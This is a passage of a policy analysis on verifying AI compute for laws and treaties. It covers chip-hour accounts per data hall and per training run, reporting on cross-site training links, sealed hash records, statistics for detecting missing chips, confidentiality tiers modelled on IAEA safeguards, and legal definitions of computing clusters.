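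A comparison with the certificate from EY CertifyPoint (2024) shows why each site needs a permanent number. Both certificates list eight data centers in Frankfurt, but the later one omits number 3 and adds number 9. A verifier who recorded only the total would have missed the difference. The two certificates cover different standards, so the difference may reflect a change in what the auditor examined rather than a closure.

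For an agreement, the provider would have to give the verifier, in confidence if necessary:

- the address and permanent number of every building or leased hall that holds AI chips, with the name of any landlord
- the region and physical zone that each one belongs to, with the dates on which it joined or left
- the number and type of AI chips in each, including chips that the provider keeps for itself and never offers for sale
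- any equipment outside the main sites that customers use through the region, such as AI zones, Local Zones and machines in customers' own buildings
- a key that translates customers' zone names into physical zones
- records that connect each billed hour to the machine that supplied it.

The last item will take the most work. Google can move a customer's running virtual machine to different hardware in the same zone without the customer doing anything, though some types have to stop and restart. An invoice that names the zone therefore can't identify the building if the zone has several. The provider's scheduling software must keep a log of which machine ran the job at each moment, and the verifier would need access to samples of that log.

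The verifier can then check the link between invoices and chips in both directions. It can pick a random invoice, ask which chips supplied the hours, and look for them in that building's inventory. It can also pick a random chip and ask who had use of it during a particular hour. Only the second check would find work that the provider never billed. The verifier should use the full sample size for a chip register in each direction.

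## Recording work that moves between sites or runs on several at once

The checks on invoices work because each chip-hour belongs to one building. But a training job can start at one site and finish at another, or use several sites at once, and each site's account then covers only part of the job.

### Three kinds of transfer

In a hardware transfer, neither site can count the hours the chips spend in transit. If 5,000 chips spend six days on a truck from site A to site B, 720,000 chip-hours are missing from both sites' records, and the gap can be traced to the shipping dates in the chip register.

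In a job transfer, the operator pauses a training run, copies its saved state to another site and restarts it there. In a joint run, several sites train the same model at the same time and exchange results over a network. Neither moves any chips, so chip counts don't change.

Suppose an operator trains a model on 20,000 chips at site A for ten days, then finishes on 20,000 chips at site B in five. A's account shows 4.8 million chip-hours and B's shows 2.4 million. The total of 7.2 million exceeds the 6.9 million needed for 10^25 operations in the earlier examples, but neither account reaches that figure alone. A joint run with 20,000 chips at A and 10,000 at B for ten days would produce the same two entries. As with Meta's four buildings, both sites' time balances could close without showing that a run had crossed the threshold.

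### Where joint runs already happen

Google disclosed in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini model across multiple data centers (cited in *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network*, Shah and Blier, 2026). *FoMoE* (Sani, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the later Gemini 2.5 as another example. The sites may have been fairly close together. SemiAnalysis describes a group of Google sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, with three about 15 miles apart and another about 50 miles away.

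Meta already trains across neighboring buildings, and *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes them as functioning as a single machine. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) report in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that 11.3% of network traffic in Meta's 100,000-GPU jobs crosses between buildings. They expect the next models to need millions of GPUs, spread over several regions because of power shortages. To prepare for these longer distances, Meta's engineers built a test network with up to 500 km of fiber wound on spools.

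Microsoft's dedicated network connects its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and near Atlanta over a much longer distance, roughly 700 miles (1,100 km). Microsoft announced the connection in November 2025, but the Wisconsin site was fully operational only in June 2026, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026). The announcement is good evidence that Microsoft intends the network for joint runs, but weaker evidence that it has trained a frontier model this way, since the announcement didn't name one.

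NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across a similar distance with far fewer chips, using about 3,000 GPUs split between two data centers roughly 1,000 km apart. The measured training speed was over 96% of that of a single site with the same number of GPUs.

Reinforcement learning is easier to split between sites, because the chips that generate answers (rollout workers) are often separate from those that update the model (trainers). The prompts and answers are small, so the updated model is the only large item that has to move between sites. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for these updates that ByteDance uses in production. In its test across two data centers, 16 trainer GPUs and 8 rollout GPUs worked on a model with 9 billion parameters. Each new version of the model crossed the link between the data centers once, to one group of rollout workers,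 and the other rollout workers then copied it from that group.

The test was small, but the engineers say it reflects production, where spare inference chips may be in a different data center from the trainers. Generating answers can take more than 90% of the training time, so the site with the rollout workers could supply most of a run's chip-hours while its work looked like ordinary inference.

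The most widely separated example also has the least impressive training results. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on three public supercomputers on two continents, up to 7,400 km apart. It reached a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for the same model trained at one site. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) A separate two-site run reached 37.5 and took 19 hours 48 minutes, while the single-site run took 5 hours 41 minutes.

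The three-site figure combines a joint run with a job transfer. Two of the supercomputers trained together and then dropped out, and the third continued alone. A ledger has to record when each site joined and left, because readers given only a list of sites would wrongly assume that all three worked together throughout.

Losing this much quality isn't inevitable. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) that a Google method for loosely connected sites matched standard training on models with up to 9 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, so the result may not hold for them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a training run for a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using links of only 2–5 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

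### How much data the sites exchange

For two sites that each train a complete copy of the model, the average traffic in each direction is:

traffic = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ seconds between exchanges

For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, an exchange transfers 2 TB, or 16 terabits. If the sites exchange corrections after every 20-second step, the link carries 800 Gbit/s each way. Shah and Blier give a figure on the order of 10 Tbit/s for a trillion one-byte parameters exchanged every second, and the same calculation gives 8 Tbit/s.

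The sites can exchange data less often. Each site then trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites combine each copy's changes since the last shared version into a new shared version and continue training from there. With an exchange every 100 steps, the average data rate falls to 8 Gbit/s.

Douillard and colleagues also spread the traffic out. They divide the model into 24 parts and exchange one part at each step, so the link carries the whole model over 24 steps instead of all at once. For a model with 5 billion parameters and one-second steps, they calculate that this takes 3.3 Gbit/s, or 0.84 Gbit/s with compression. Standard training would need 198 Gbit/s to keep the chips busy 95% of the time. The formula gives only 80 Gbit/s for standard training. The need is presumably higher because the chips can't wait, so the exchange has to fit into part of each step. A link's average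 traffic can therefore be well below the capacity the run needs.

| Pattern for a trillion-parameter model | Data per exchange | Interval | Average traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint run, exchange after every step | 2 TB each way | 20 seconds | 800 Gbit/s |
| Joint run, each part exchanged every 24 steps | 2 TB each way | 8 minutes | 33 Gbit/s |
| Joint run, exchange every 100 steps | 2 TB each way | 33 minutes | 8 Gbit/s |
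| Reinforcement learning, new model every ten minutes | 2 TB one way | 10 minutes | 27 Gbit/s |

The verifier can't tell what a link is for just from how much traffic it carries. In the earlier gateway example, 100,000 GPUs serving customers sent out up to 40 GB per second (320 Gbit/s), which is 40 times the traffic of the joint run that exchanges data every 100 steps. So the operator has to declare the purpose of each link, and the verifier needs samples of the data to check the declaration.

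Infrequent exchanges do make the data much cheaper to keep. At the storage price in that gateway example, a year of outgoing data at 800 Gbit/s would take about 3,150 PB of disk space and cost around €56 million per site. At 8 Gbit/s, it would cost about €0.6 million.

### How quickly a job can move

To move a training job, the operator has to copy its saved state, which includes the model's parameters, a more precise copy of them, and running averages that guide the training. At 16 bytes per parameter, the saved state of a trillion-parameter model is 16 TB. A 400 Gbit/s link carries 50 GB per second, so the copy takes 320 seconds.

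If 20,000 chips waited for the copy to finish, they would lose about 1,800 chip-hours, or 0.02% of the run in the earlier example. A monthly balance could never reveal a gap that small, so the operator has to report the move as an event. The report should give the two sites, the times of the pause and restart, and a fingerprint of the saved state. Such moves could become routine. Microsoft says its network lets it allocate work among its sites dynamically to make the best use of their GPUs.

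A job transfer also differs from a shipment of plutonium because site A still has the saved state after site B receives it. The operator could therefore restart the job at both sites, and the two resulting models would share the 4.8 million chip-hours that site A used before the copy. Those hours should count in full toward the legal threshold for each model, because each benefited from all that training, but they should count only once in the time balance, because the chips ran them only once.

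### One account for linked sites

The first option is to put A and B in the same account, as INFCIRC/153 allows the IAEA to do with material balance areas at different sites. The verifier would then draw up a single time balance that records all 7.2 million chip-hours for the run.

This would make the traffic between the sites internal. Nobody would have to interpret 800 Gbit/s of corrections, and gateways would be needed only on links to places outside the account. The total would also stay the same if the operator moved a job from one site to the other.

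Combining campuses in one account makes the balance less sensitive. Two campuses the size of Abilene would have about 800,000 chips and 576 million available chip-hours a month. If their percentage errors were the same as those of the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, the combined account would have a typical error of about 10.6 million chip-hours, more than a whole run of 10^25 operations. Separate accounts would have typical errors of 5.3 million chip-hours each. That is still poor, but the verifier would know which campus had the larger remainder.

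The boundary would also be very long. Inspectors can watch a fiber route between neighboring buildings, but they can't guard 700 miles of cable. They would have to rely on equipment at both ends to show that the data arrived intact, and separate accounts would need much the same equipment.

It's also hard to know where to stop merging accounts. If a network link were enough, most of Microsoft could end up in one account, because the company says it has connected the Atlanta site to the one in Wisconsin, to older AI supercomputers and to its wider global network of data centers. The groups of chips working on a model can also change during a run. In one of Douillard and colleagues' experiments, the number of groups rose temporarily from 4 to as many as 16, to imitate spare capacity that becomes available at night.

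A combined account is best for sites that have the same operator, a permanent connection and a short cable route, as Google's sites around Council Bluffs may have. It is least suitable for sites in different countries. The supercomputers that Palanciyan and colleagues used belong to separate institutions, so no single operator could make a declaration for all of them.

### Paired entries for each link

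Alternatively, each site could keep its own account and report how it used every link to another site. The two reports should match, like the paired records of a nuclear shipment. An entry for a link could give:

- the link and the sites at each end
- the start and end of the reporting period
- the amount of data sent in each direction
- the declared purpose, such as a joint run, a saved state or a finished model
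- fingerprints of the data.

The fingerprints make this comparison stricter than the nuclear version, because a digital file should be identical at both ends, while two scales can give slightly different weights for the same plutonium. The gateways at A and B would have to divide the data stream at the same points, or the fingerprints would differ even if every byte arrived. They would also have to fingerprint the data before A encrypts it and after B decrypts it.

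Some training software already keeps similar records. A machine that offers a new model version through TensorHub calculates a checksum for each block of parameters, and the receiver checks it after the transfer. TensorHub also keeps a list of which machines hold which version. Ye and colleagues designed the checksums to confirm that transfers were correct, so an agreement between rivals would probably need stronger cryptographic fingerprints. But an operator with such a system could fill in much of a link entry automatically.

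Paired entries are particularly useful when one is missing. If A reports sending 16 TB and no declared site reports receiving it, the verifier can ask A where the data went. With a combined account for A and B, the verifier could answer that question only by also recording the traffic that left the pair.

The main objection is that the amount of data a site sends doesn't measure how much computing it does. A site with 1,000 chips and a site with 50,000 can send the same 2 TB of corrections. The entries can show that A and B worked on the same model, but the verifier still needs their chip-hours to know how much work each did.

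Unlike plutonium, data can also be copied or combined in transit. Shah and Blier propose a network that copies one outgoing stream for several recipients and adds incoming streams together before delivering them, so the number of shipments might not match the number of receipts. They work for a foundation connected with such a network, and they illustrated their proposal with simulations rather than a real training run. If operators adopt it, the records would need entries for the network's own equipment to explain the difference.

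Some of the data also goes to machines without any AI chips. In Douillard and colleagues' system, the groups of chips normally send their updates to a central synchronizer that runs on ordinary processors, rather than to each other. Palanciyan and colleagues coordinated all three supercomputers from a single virtual machine. If an agreement gave accounts only to places with AI chips, no one would file the coordinating machine's half of these entries. The agreement should require an account for any machine that coordinates a joint run, even if the account lists zero AI chips.

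The number of entries is manageable if the sites summarize them. A joint run with 20-second steps makes about 130,000 exchanges in 30 days, but hourly totals would reduce that to 720 entries per link. The sites would still have to keep the underlying data for later checks or be able to reproduce it. Douillard and colleagues log events so that a joint run can be replayed exactly, even though its timing is unpredictable. If that works at full scale, the operator could store much less than 3,150 PB a year.

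### An account for each training run

The two options so far both start from places. The verifier could instead give each large training run a number and an account of its own, and add up the chip-hours that every site spent on it:

run total = chip-hours at site A + chip-hours at site B + chip-hours at any other sites

The joint run in the example would have one account with 7.2 million chip-hours, and so would the job that moved from A to B. A single account suits laws and agreements that set limits per training run, because it measures what they limit. It can also easily include rollout workers in another data center, whose hours might otherwise be recorded only as inference.

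Palanciyan and colleagues kept a ledger of this kind, although they used it to divide up training text rather than to verify anything. A coordinator split the text into blocks and leased them to the sites. If a site stopped confirming that it was still working, the coordinator reassigned its blocks. When a Frontier job failed while holding nine blocks, the coordinator gave five to LUMI and four to the restarted Frontier job, and the two sites completed all nine.

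| Supercomputer | Blocks leased | Blocks completed | Blocks taken back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 1,195 | 1,181 | 14 |
| LUMI | 656 | 649 | 7 |
| Snellius | 219 | 215 | 4 |
| Total | 2,070 | 2,045 | 25 |

The 2,045 completed blocks and 25 returned blocks add up to the 2,070 leased, so the ledger balances. Each site had to save its model before reporting a block as complete, so that a crash couldn't leave a record of work that was missing from the saved model. A run register could adopt the same rule.

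However, blocks of text are a poor substitute for chip-hours. A site gets credit for a block only when it finishes that block, even though its chips also work on blocks it loses. Chips can also spend much of their time waiting. In one two-site test, the faster site finished 127 seconds early and was idle for 75% of the training phase. The run account should include all the chip-hours reserved for the run and list waiting time on a separate line.

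How the model is divided among sites also affects the count. When every site has a complete copy, each processes different text, so the total is the sum across sites. But the operator can also give each site only some of the model's layers. All the text then passes through every site, and a sum across two sites would count it twice. Li and colleagues found that splitting the layers this way can be better for mixture-of-experts models with many experts. Counting chip-hours avoids the double counting, although the verifier still has to convert them site by site if the sites have different chips.

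Someone also has to decide where a run begins and ends. A developer may pause a model's training for a month, continue it on new text and then apply reinforcement learning, or train several versions from one saved state. The register can handle this if each run's entry includes the saved state it started from, with a fingerprint that matches the end of an earlier run. The verifier can then add up the compute used over a model's whole history. Developers and regulators would still argue about what belongs in that history, as in the dispute over whether to count the training of a teacher model.

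The most serious weakness of using runs as the unit is that a run isn't a physical place. Inspectors can visit an undeclared building if they find it, but an undeclared run exists only as work on chips whose time the operator may have recorded as something else. A register of runs can't reveal the omission by itself, but the site accounts can, because the missing run's hours would still have to appear there as other work, as idle time or in the unexplained remainder.

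The run account is therefore most useful as an addition to the site accounts. The verifier can choose a registered run and check its hours at each site, or choose chips at random and ask which run they were working on. The verifier can also compare paired entries, since two sites in a joint run should report exchanges for the same period under the same run number. If the sites have different operators, each can declare its own part without taking responsibility for hours it can't see.

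### Limiting training across sites

Monitoring may also require limits on runs that span several sites. A verifier trying to account for all the data entering and leaving a site has the most difficulty with the links between training sites, because they are long and carry a lot of data. If one of the sites isn't monitored, the verifier can't know how many chips contributed to the run. Restricting each run to one monitored site would remove the problem, and operators might not lose much if future campuses are large enough to train almost any model.

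At the rate in the earlier examples, a single large campus with 400,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about a week. A ban on joint runs would therefore slow the largest training runs without making runs of that size impossible.

The companies building these sites don't seem to expect one campus to be enough, though. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said that training across regions had become necessary at Microsoft's scale. Li and colleagues expect the same at Meta because local power supplies are limited. A ban would also favor companies with one very large site over companies with the same number of chips in several places, and give operators a reason to build even larger campuses.

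Public researchers would also lose something. Palanciyan and colleagues combined supercomputers because no single institution had given them enough time to train a model. Their single-site comparison processed about 4 billion tokens, which took roughly 1.4 × 10^19 operations by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is about 700,000 times smaller than a run of 10^25 operations, so an agreement could exempt projects of this size with little risk.

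A ban would also be difficult to define. Operators have to send finished models from training sites to the sites that serve customers, and they use the same links to send a new version every few minutes for reinforcement learning. A limit on link speed would affect some training methods much more than others, since traffic for the same model ranges from 8 to 800 Gbit/s in the examples above.

A narrower limit looks better. The agreement could allow joint runs above a certain size only between declared sites, and only if the operators register the run and report the links at both ends. Operators could still use several campuses for one model, and the verifier would know every site whose chip-hours belong in the total. Until the equipment for checking a link is ready, the sites on that link could continue to train separately.

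## How much detail to declare

A declaration that helps a verifier find missing chips can also help a competitor copy the operator's methods. Both effects grow with the level of detail.

| Declaration | What a competitor or rival state could learn | What the verifier loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip serial numbers and repairs | Suppliers, delivery dates and failure rates | The means to trace a missing chip |
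| Rack layout | How the operator probably divides its models among chips | The means to choose which racks to open |
| Hourly use | When training runs start, pause and end | Early warning of undeclared work |
| Hall totals | How fast each hall is filling | The location of a shortfall |
| Site totals | Roughly how much the operator has invested | Any figure to check |

Serial numbers with dates show who supplies the operator and how quickly. Repair records show how reliable the chips are, which matters to states as well as rival chip makers. At the higher rate estimated earlier, a 100,000-chip cluster has about 760 chip faults a month. If each fault required a new chip and an embargo cut off the supply, the cluster would lose about 9% of its chips in a year.

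A rack plan is less direct evidence, because software can regroup chips without moving them. But if racks come in groups of four with slow links between the groups, the operator probably runs models that fit on 288 chips.

Hourly usage data is more sensitive. If 100,000 chips run at full load for 30 days and then drop to half, they have probably just finished a large training run, and a competitor who saw this could prepare for a new model. Power readings every second would reveal still more, since Baker and colleagues expect the pattern of power use over time to help identify the kind of work the chips are doing.

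Declaring site totals reveals the least, since outsiders can already estimate them. A site with 100,000 chips implies an investment of about $8 billion, assuming 2.15 kW per chip, as at Colossus 2, and Epoch AI's construction costs.

Figures that look harmless separately can reveal more in combination. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a trade association for technology companies, argued that under the EU's plan to collect energy data from data centers, competitors could use a total rack count to work out an operator's hardware and services, and that the risk grows when they see all the indicators together. The power figures for NVIDIA's racks support this. A competitor learns little from a total of 1,000 racks or 227 MW alone. But dividing the power by the number of racks gives 227 kW per rack, which points to a Vera Rubin NVL72 rather than the previous year's 140 kW racks.

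DIGITALEUROPE also warned that attackers could use electricity and traffic figures to identify strategically important sites. This is a stronger argument for withholding figures about a 10 MW site than about a gigawatt campus, which attackers can find anyway.

### What 500 missing chips look like in ten halls

Suppose an operator has ten halls with 10,000 chips each, and the verifier estimates the number of chips in each hall from its power use. Each estimate has a standard error of 1%, or 100 chips. If 500 chips are missing from one hall, the gap is five standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance.

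Suppose instead that the operator declares only the total for all ten halls. If the meters' errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the pooled error is √10 × 100, or about 316 chips, and the same gap is only 1.6 standard errors. If all the meters have the same error, nothing cancels, so the pooled error is 10 × 100 = 1,000 chips and the gap is half a standard error.

| Account | Standard error, in chips | Gap of 500 chips, in standard errors |
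|---|---|---|
| One hall | 100 | 5.0 |
| Ten halls pooled, independent errors | 316 | 1.6 |
| Ten halls pooled, half of each meter's error variance shared | 742 | 0.7 |
| Ten halls pooled, all meters err alike | 1,000 | 0.5 |

Some shared error is likely, because the operator may buy all its meters from one supplier and calibrate them the same way, and the verifier will probably assume the same power per chip in every hall. Even a partly shared error removes most of the benefit of averaging, as the third row shows.

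This problem comes from measuring chips instead of counting them. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, any material unaccounted for (MUF) in an area of countable items needs investigating, whereas inspectors expect some in an area that handles powder or liquid. A verifier who infers the number of chips from a power meter also has to expect some discrepancy with the declared number.

The glossary gives an expected error of 0.2% for a uranium enrichment plant and 1% for a plutonium reprocessing plant, the same as for the hall. Burr's *Material Balance Areas and Frequencies For Large Reprocessing Plants* explains that the largest reprocessing plants will probably miss the IAEA's goal for detecting a slow diversion of plutonium over about a year, because their errors grow roughly in proportion to the quantity they handle.

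### When smaller accounts don't help

Smaller accounts aren't always better. Avenhaus and Jaech's *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* studied this question for nuclear plants. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* summarizes the result: for a fixed false alarm rate, dividing an area doesn't improve the chance of detecting a loss spread over several areas, and may reduce it.

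In the ten-hall example, suppose the verifier accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it draws up the accounts, and the meters' errors are independent. If it pools the halls into one account, it can raise an alarm at a shortfall of 520 chips. With ten separate accounts, there are ten chances for a false alarm, so each hall's threshold has to be 257 chips, or about 2.6 standard errors.

| Where the 500 chips are missing from | Chance of detection with ten hall accounts | Chance of detection with one pooled account |
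|---|---|---|
| One hall | 99% | 47% |
| All ten halls, 50 from each | 18% | 47% |

A verifier needs the hall figures to run the hall test, and can also run the pooled test by adding the ten figures together. If the verifier split the 5% allowance equally between the two tests, the chance of detection would still be about 99% for the concentrated loss and at least 35% for the scattered one.

Figures for each hall also help the verifier find missing chips when all the meters have the same error. If every meter reads 1% high, a hall that is 500 chips short still stands out from the other nine. If every hall were missing 50 chips, comparing them would not reveal the loss, so the verifier would need a physical count or a second kind of meter.

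The same result applies to time. Sandia National Laboratories points out that monthly balances are no better than a single three-month balance at detecting a loss spread over the three months. Frequent reports mainly speed up detection. A 100,000-chip cluster can perform 10^25 operations in less than three days, so a verifier who waited for the best possible statistics would often be too late.

Pooling also lets discrepancies between halls cancel out, which better meters can't correct. If hall 3 is 500 chips short of its declared number and hall 7 has 500 too many, the pooled account balances even if inspectors count every chip perfectly.

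A technician may have innocently moved seven racks without updating the records, but the move still matters if hall 3 serves customers and hall 7 trains models under a stricter limit. The two differences may also be unrelated. If 500 chips have disappeared from hall 3 and hall 7 has received 500 unrecorded ones, neither problem shows up in the total.

But finer metering costs more. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data center. Measuring each chip precisely might require redesigning servers to fit a device between every chip and its power supply. In the example, ten hall meters provide most of the benefit with a tiny fraction of the equipment that chip-level metering would need.

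### How much detail the rule needs

The operators' best argument for declaring less is that a leak is permanent. If reports prove too vague, an agreement can require more detail the next year, but it can't take back what a rival has already learned. In the worst case, the verifier is also the rival. Cankaya designs the monitoring system on the assumption that a verifying state and its companies may work together to steal the operator's models, code and training data.

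DIGITALEUROPE objected that customers who rent space in a shared data center would have to give another business confidential data, including their own customers' data. The same would happen if an AI developer had to report through its landlord.

Cankaya's claim that totals alone aren't enough supports the verifier's side. The hardest violation to detect is running an approved model for a prohibited purpose, such as fraud, because the chips, hours and power could all be the same as for permitted work.

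By this argument, smaller accounting units would not be enough to reveal the fraud. Even a chip-by-chip, hour-by-hour account records only how much work the chips did, so detecting the fraud requires evidence of what that work was.

Whether an agreement needs evidence of how chips are used depends on its rules. Baker and colleagues point out that a cap on how much AI computing each party owns requires only declarations of ownership and a search for undeclared clusters. If the rules cover only model development, the verifier can first confirm how much computing went to development and then examine just that part.

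Cankaya's claim is convincing for rules about particular models and uses, but it doesn't apply to a simple cap on chips. The parties should agree on the rule before they argue about the level of detail. Otherwise they might spend years negotiating access to records that the verifier doesn't need.

### Special areas and on-site review

INFCIRC/153 offers two ways to protect sensitive details without leaving material out of the accounts. One is to set up a special area around a sensitive step, which for AI could be a hall that trains an unreleased model. The verifier would count the chips, meter the power and monitor the links at the boundary, but wouldn't see how the racks are arranged or how the model is trained.

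In the example, a special area around one hall wouldn't weaken the test for missing chips, because the hall would still have its own account. But the verifier would lose most of its ability to check what the chips inside were doing, so it would need to guard the boundary more closely. A rival would also learn which hall the operator considers most valuable. The operator could avoid this by asking for special areas around several halls, but each extra one would leave the verifier with less to check.

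An AI agreement should be much more cautious about copying paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, which lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that its commitments don't prohibit. The IAEA still learns the total quantity and composition of this material, but nothing secret about the use. If an AI agreement let a state withdraw a military hall with 10,000 chips on the same terms, the state could complete a training run of 10^25 operations there in 29 days, at the rate in the earlier examples.

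Paragraph 8 contains the other protection. If a state considers design information particularly sensitive, the IAEA must be prepared to examine it on the state's premises. The state doesn't have to send a copy, provided inspectors can easily examine the information there again. An AI operator could use this rule for rack plans, network diagrams and repair records. Baker and colleagues suggest something similar for meter logs, which inspectors would read on site under the owner's supervision.

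If the documents stay on site, the main burden is inspectors' time rather than equipment. Inspectors have to travel for every question, and they can't easily compare the documents of two rival operators or show them to experts at home. They also need to know that the plan they see in June is the one they saw in March. They could check this with a sealed copy or a hash, a short fingerprint of the kind that data center gateways also produce.

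On-site review works well for documents that seldom change, but inspectors who visit every three months could find a problem in hourly records up to three months late.

### Sealed records

The scheme for gateway traffic, in which the verifier holds the hashes and the operator opens a random sample, would also work for chip and rack records.

One hash can cover a very large number of records. In a structure called a Merkle tree, the operator hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash remains. For the ten halls, an hourly entry for every chip would make 72 million entries in a 30-day month. At 100 bytes each, they would take up 7.2 GB, which fits on a phone. To let a verifier check one entry, the operator would provide the entry and about 27 other hashes, which are enough to recalculate the final one.

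Under the sampling rule for chip registers, a verifier who opens 3,000 entries, or about one in 24,000, would have a 95% chance of finding a false one if 0.1% are false. Each entry would also need to contain a random number, because otherwise it would be easy to guess whether its hash stood for "idle" or "working".

A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the record, but the record could have been wrong from the beginning, so inspectors still have to compare some of the opened entries with the chips or with a meter that the operator doesn't control.

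Records of the work are much more sensitive than chip entries, because they may include users' questions or parts of a model. In Cankaya's design, the operator opens these records only inside a secure facility, which gives the verifier an answer in a format both sides have agreed on. Baker and colleagues say the answer could be as short as "compliant" or "not compliant". Longer answers would help resolve doubts, but Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes could leak an algorithm.

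Storage is a small part of the cost. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data costs about 0.01% or less of what it costs to process it. The whole monitoring system is more expensive. Cankaya thinks operators will accept it only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At Epoch AI's prices, the servers and networks for the ten halls would cost about $5.6 billion, so those limits would be $560 million and $56 million.

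Privacy may be a bigger obstacle. Some AI companies promise not to keep any data from certain customers. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could delete data after a few days if the checks find nothing wrong, or that large customers could keep their own logs. The verifier could also choose a random sample from the hashes, without seeing the data, and the operator would then store only the sampled data.

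The design might no longer need the secure facility if operators could use zero-knowledge proofs, which let them prove that a record meets a rule without revealing the record. In a later update, Cankaya reports having underestimated how soon these proofs could be practical.

### Delays, rounding and tiers

Delaying a report protects information that loses its value over time, such as the date when a training run will finish. But even under INFCIRC/153, which requires monthly reports within 30 days of the end of the month, a change can go unreported for about 60 days. The cluster in the example could complete about 20 training runs of 10^25 operations in that time.

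A hash removes much of this conflict. The operator could send the hash immediately and reveal the record after releasing the model. The verifier would still learn about a violation late, but the operator couldn't rewrite the record in the meantime. Alarms for urgent problems would have to work without the delay.

Even mild rounding can hide the loss that matters. If an operator rounds each hall's count to the nearest 1,000 chips, the declared number may be wrong by up to 500. Rounding adds a standard error of about 289 chips, which combines with the meter's standard error of 100 to give about 305. A gap of 500 chips then falls from 5 standard errors to 1.6, so the verifier loses about as much sensitivity as it would by pooling all ten halls.

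Rounding to the nearest 100 chips makes almost no difference, since the gap would still be 4.8 standard errors. A sensible rule is to round a figure no more coarsely than the error in the measurement used to check it.

Governments can also give different readers different levels of detail. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) already does this for data centers' energy use. Operators file a separate report for every data center, even if several share a campus. The European Commission can see all the reports, each member state can see those from its own territory, and the public sees only national and EU totals.

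The regulation also shows how operators can shape such a system. DIGITALEUROPE feared that competitors or campaign groups would obtain the individual reports through freedom-of-information laws. It proposed a clause to keep them confidential, and two months later the Commission adopted one in almost the same words. The Commission did not adopt DIGITALEUROPE's other proposal, that authorities should erase the reports within two years.

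Erasing records would be a problem for an AI verifier, who may need old ones to add up a model's whole training history. INFCIRC/153 requires states to keep their records for at least five years. Hashes offer a compromise here too. The verifier could delete the detailed reports and keep the hashes, while the operator keeps the originals.

For the ten halls, the public could see a national total, the verifier could receive hall totals in confidence, and the operator could keep the chip and rack records and share only their hashes. This would protect less information in a country with only one large AI site, because the national total would be nearly the same as the site total. The confidential tier also depends on who holds it. Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 restricts what the IAEA may pass on, even to its own staff, but a rival state that does its own verification is both inspector and competitor.

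### Starting with coarse declarations

Coarse declarations have a practical advantage at first, because nobody yet knows how large the ordinary errors are. DIGITALEUROPE asked for leniency in the first year of the EU scheme and still favored a phased, evidence-based approach to performance standards in 2026 (DIGITALEUROPE, 2026). The regulation let operators leave out some figures in the first reporting period if they explained the technical reason.

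The parties to an AI agreement have even more reason to learn from a trial period. Cankaya wants them to test the system and identify typical false alarms before they rely on it. Declaring hall totals for a year would show how often the accounts fail to balance even when the parties report honestly. It would also give each side some experience of how the other treats confidential information.

Starting this way is risky because nobody can recover details the operator never recorded. If the parties decide in the third year that they need hourly records, they won't be able to check the first two years. The agreement should therefore require operators to keep and hash detailed records from the first day, even if the verifier has no right to open them yet.

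Hall totals look like the best level for the first reports. Site totals would be easier to negotiate, but they would give the verifier only a 47% chance of detecting a loss of 500 chips from one hall. Hall totals raise that chance to 99% and reveal little more than site totals.

The agreement could then make the verifier's access depend on the results. Baker and colleagues propose responding to ambiguous findings first with a request for clarification, then with a focused investigation and more intrusive checks. In the example, if a hall was more than 257 chips short, the verifier would first ask about the gap. If the answer didn't explain it, the verifier could open that hall's rack records, and then its chip records, while the records for the other nine halls stayed sealed.

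In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. Switching off one whole hall would lose 240,000 chip-hours a day. With a 5% false alarm rate and monthly accounts, an honest operator would get a question about once every 20 months, so the early steps need to be routine and take little effort. Cankaya adds that the procedure must end by deciding whether the cause was a technical error or cheating, because a state that could always blame a malfunction would have less reason to comply.

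## Writing the unit into a law or treaty

An operator has to report totals for its data halls only if a legal definition covers those halls. Governments and researchers have drafted several such definitions since 2023. Depending on the wording, the same 100,000 chips can count as one cluster, several clusters or none.

### What the existing definitions test

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the US Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster qualified if its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", had network links of over 100 Gbit/s, and had a peak capacity of 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

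BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, had meanwhile proposed a permanent version. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) leaves out the requirement for a single data center. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted that it also raised the network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s. BIS never put the proposal into force.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, wrote the draft treaty whose rule on switched-off chips was discussed above. No government has adopted the draft, which defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if a network lets them run workloads together.

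Two other definitions set their thresholds in electrical power. The EU's current reporting scheme covers data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment. The White House's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, applies to facilities that need more than 100 MW of new load dedicated to AI. Developers want to qualify for the order because it speeds up permits, but they have a reason to avoid being covered by a definition that limits computing.

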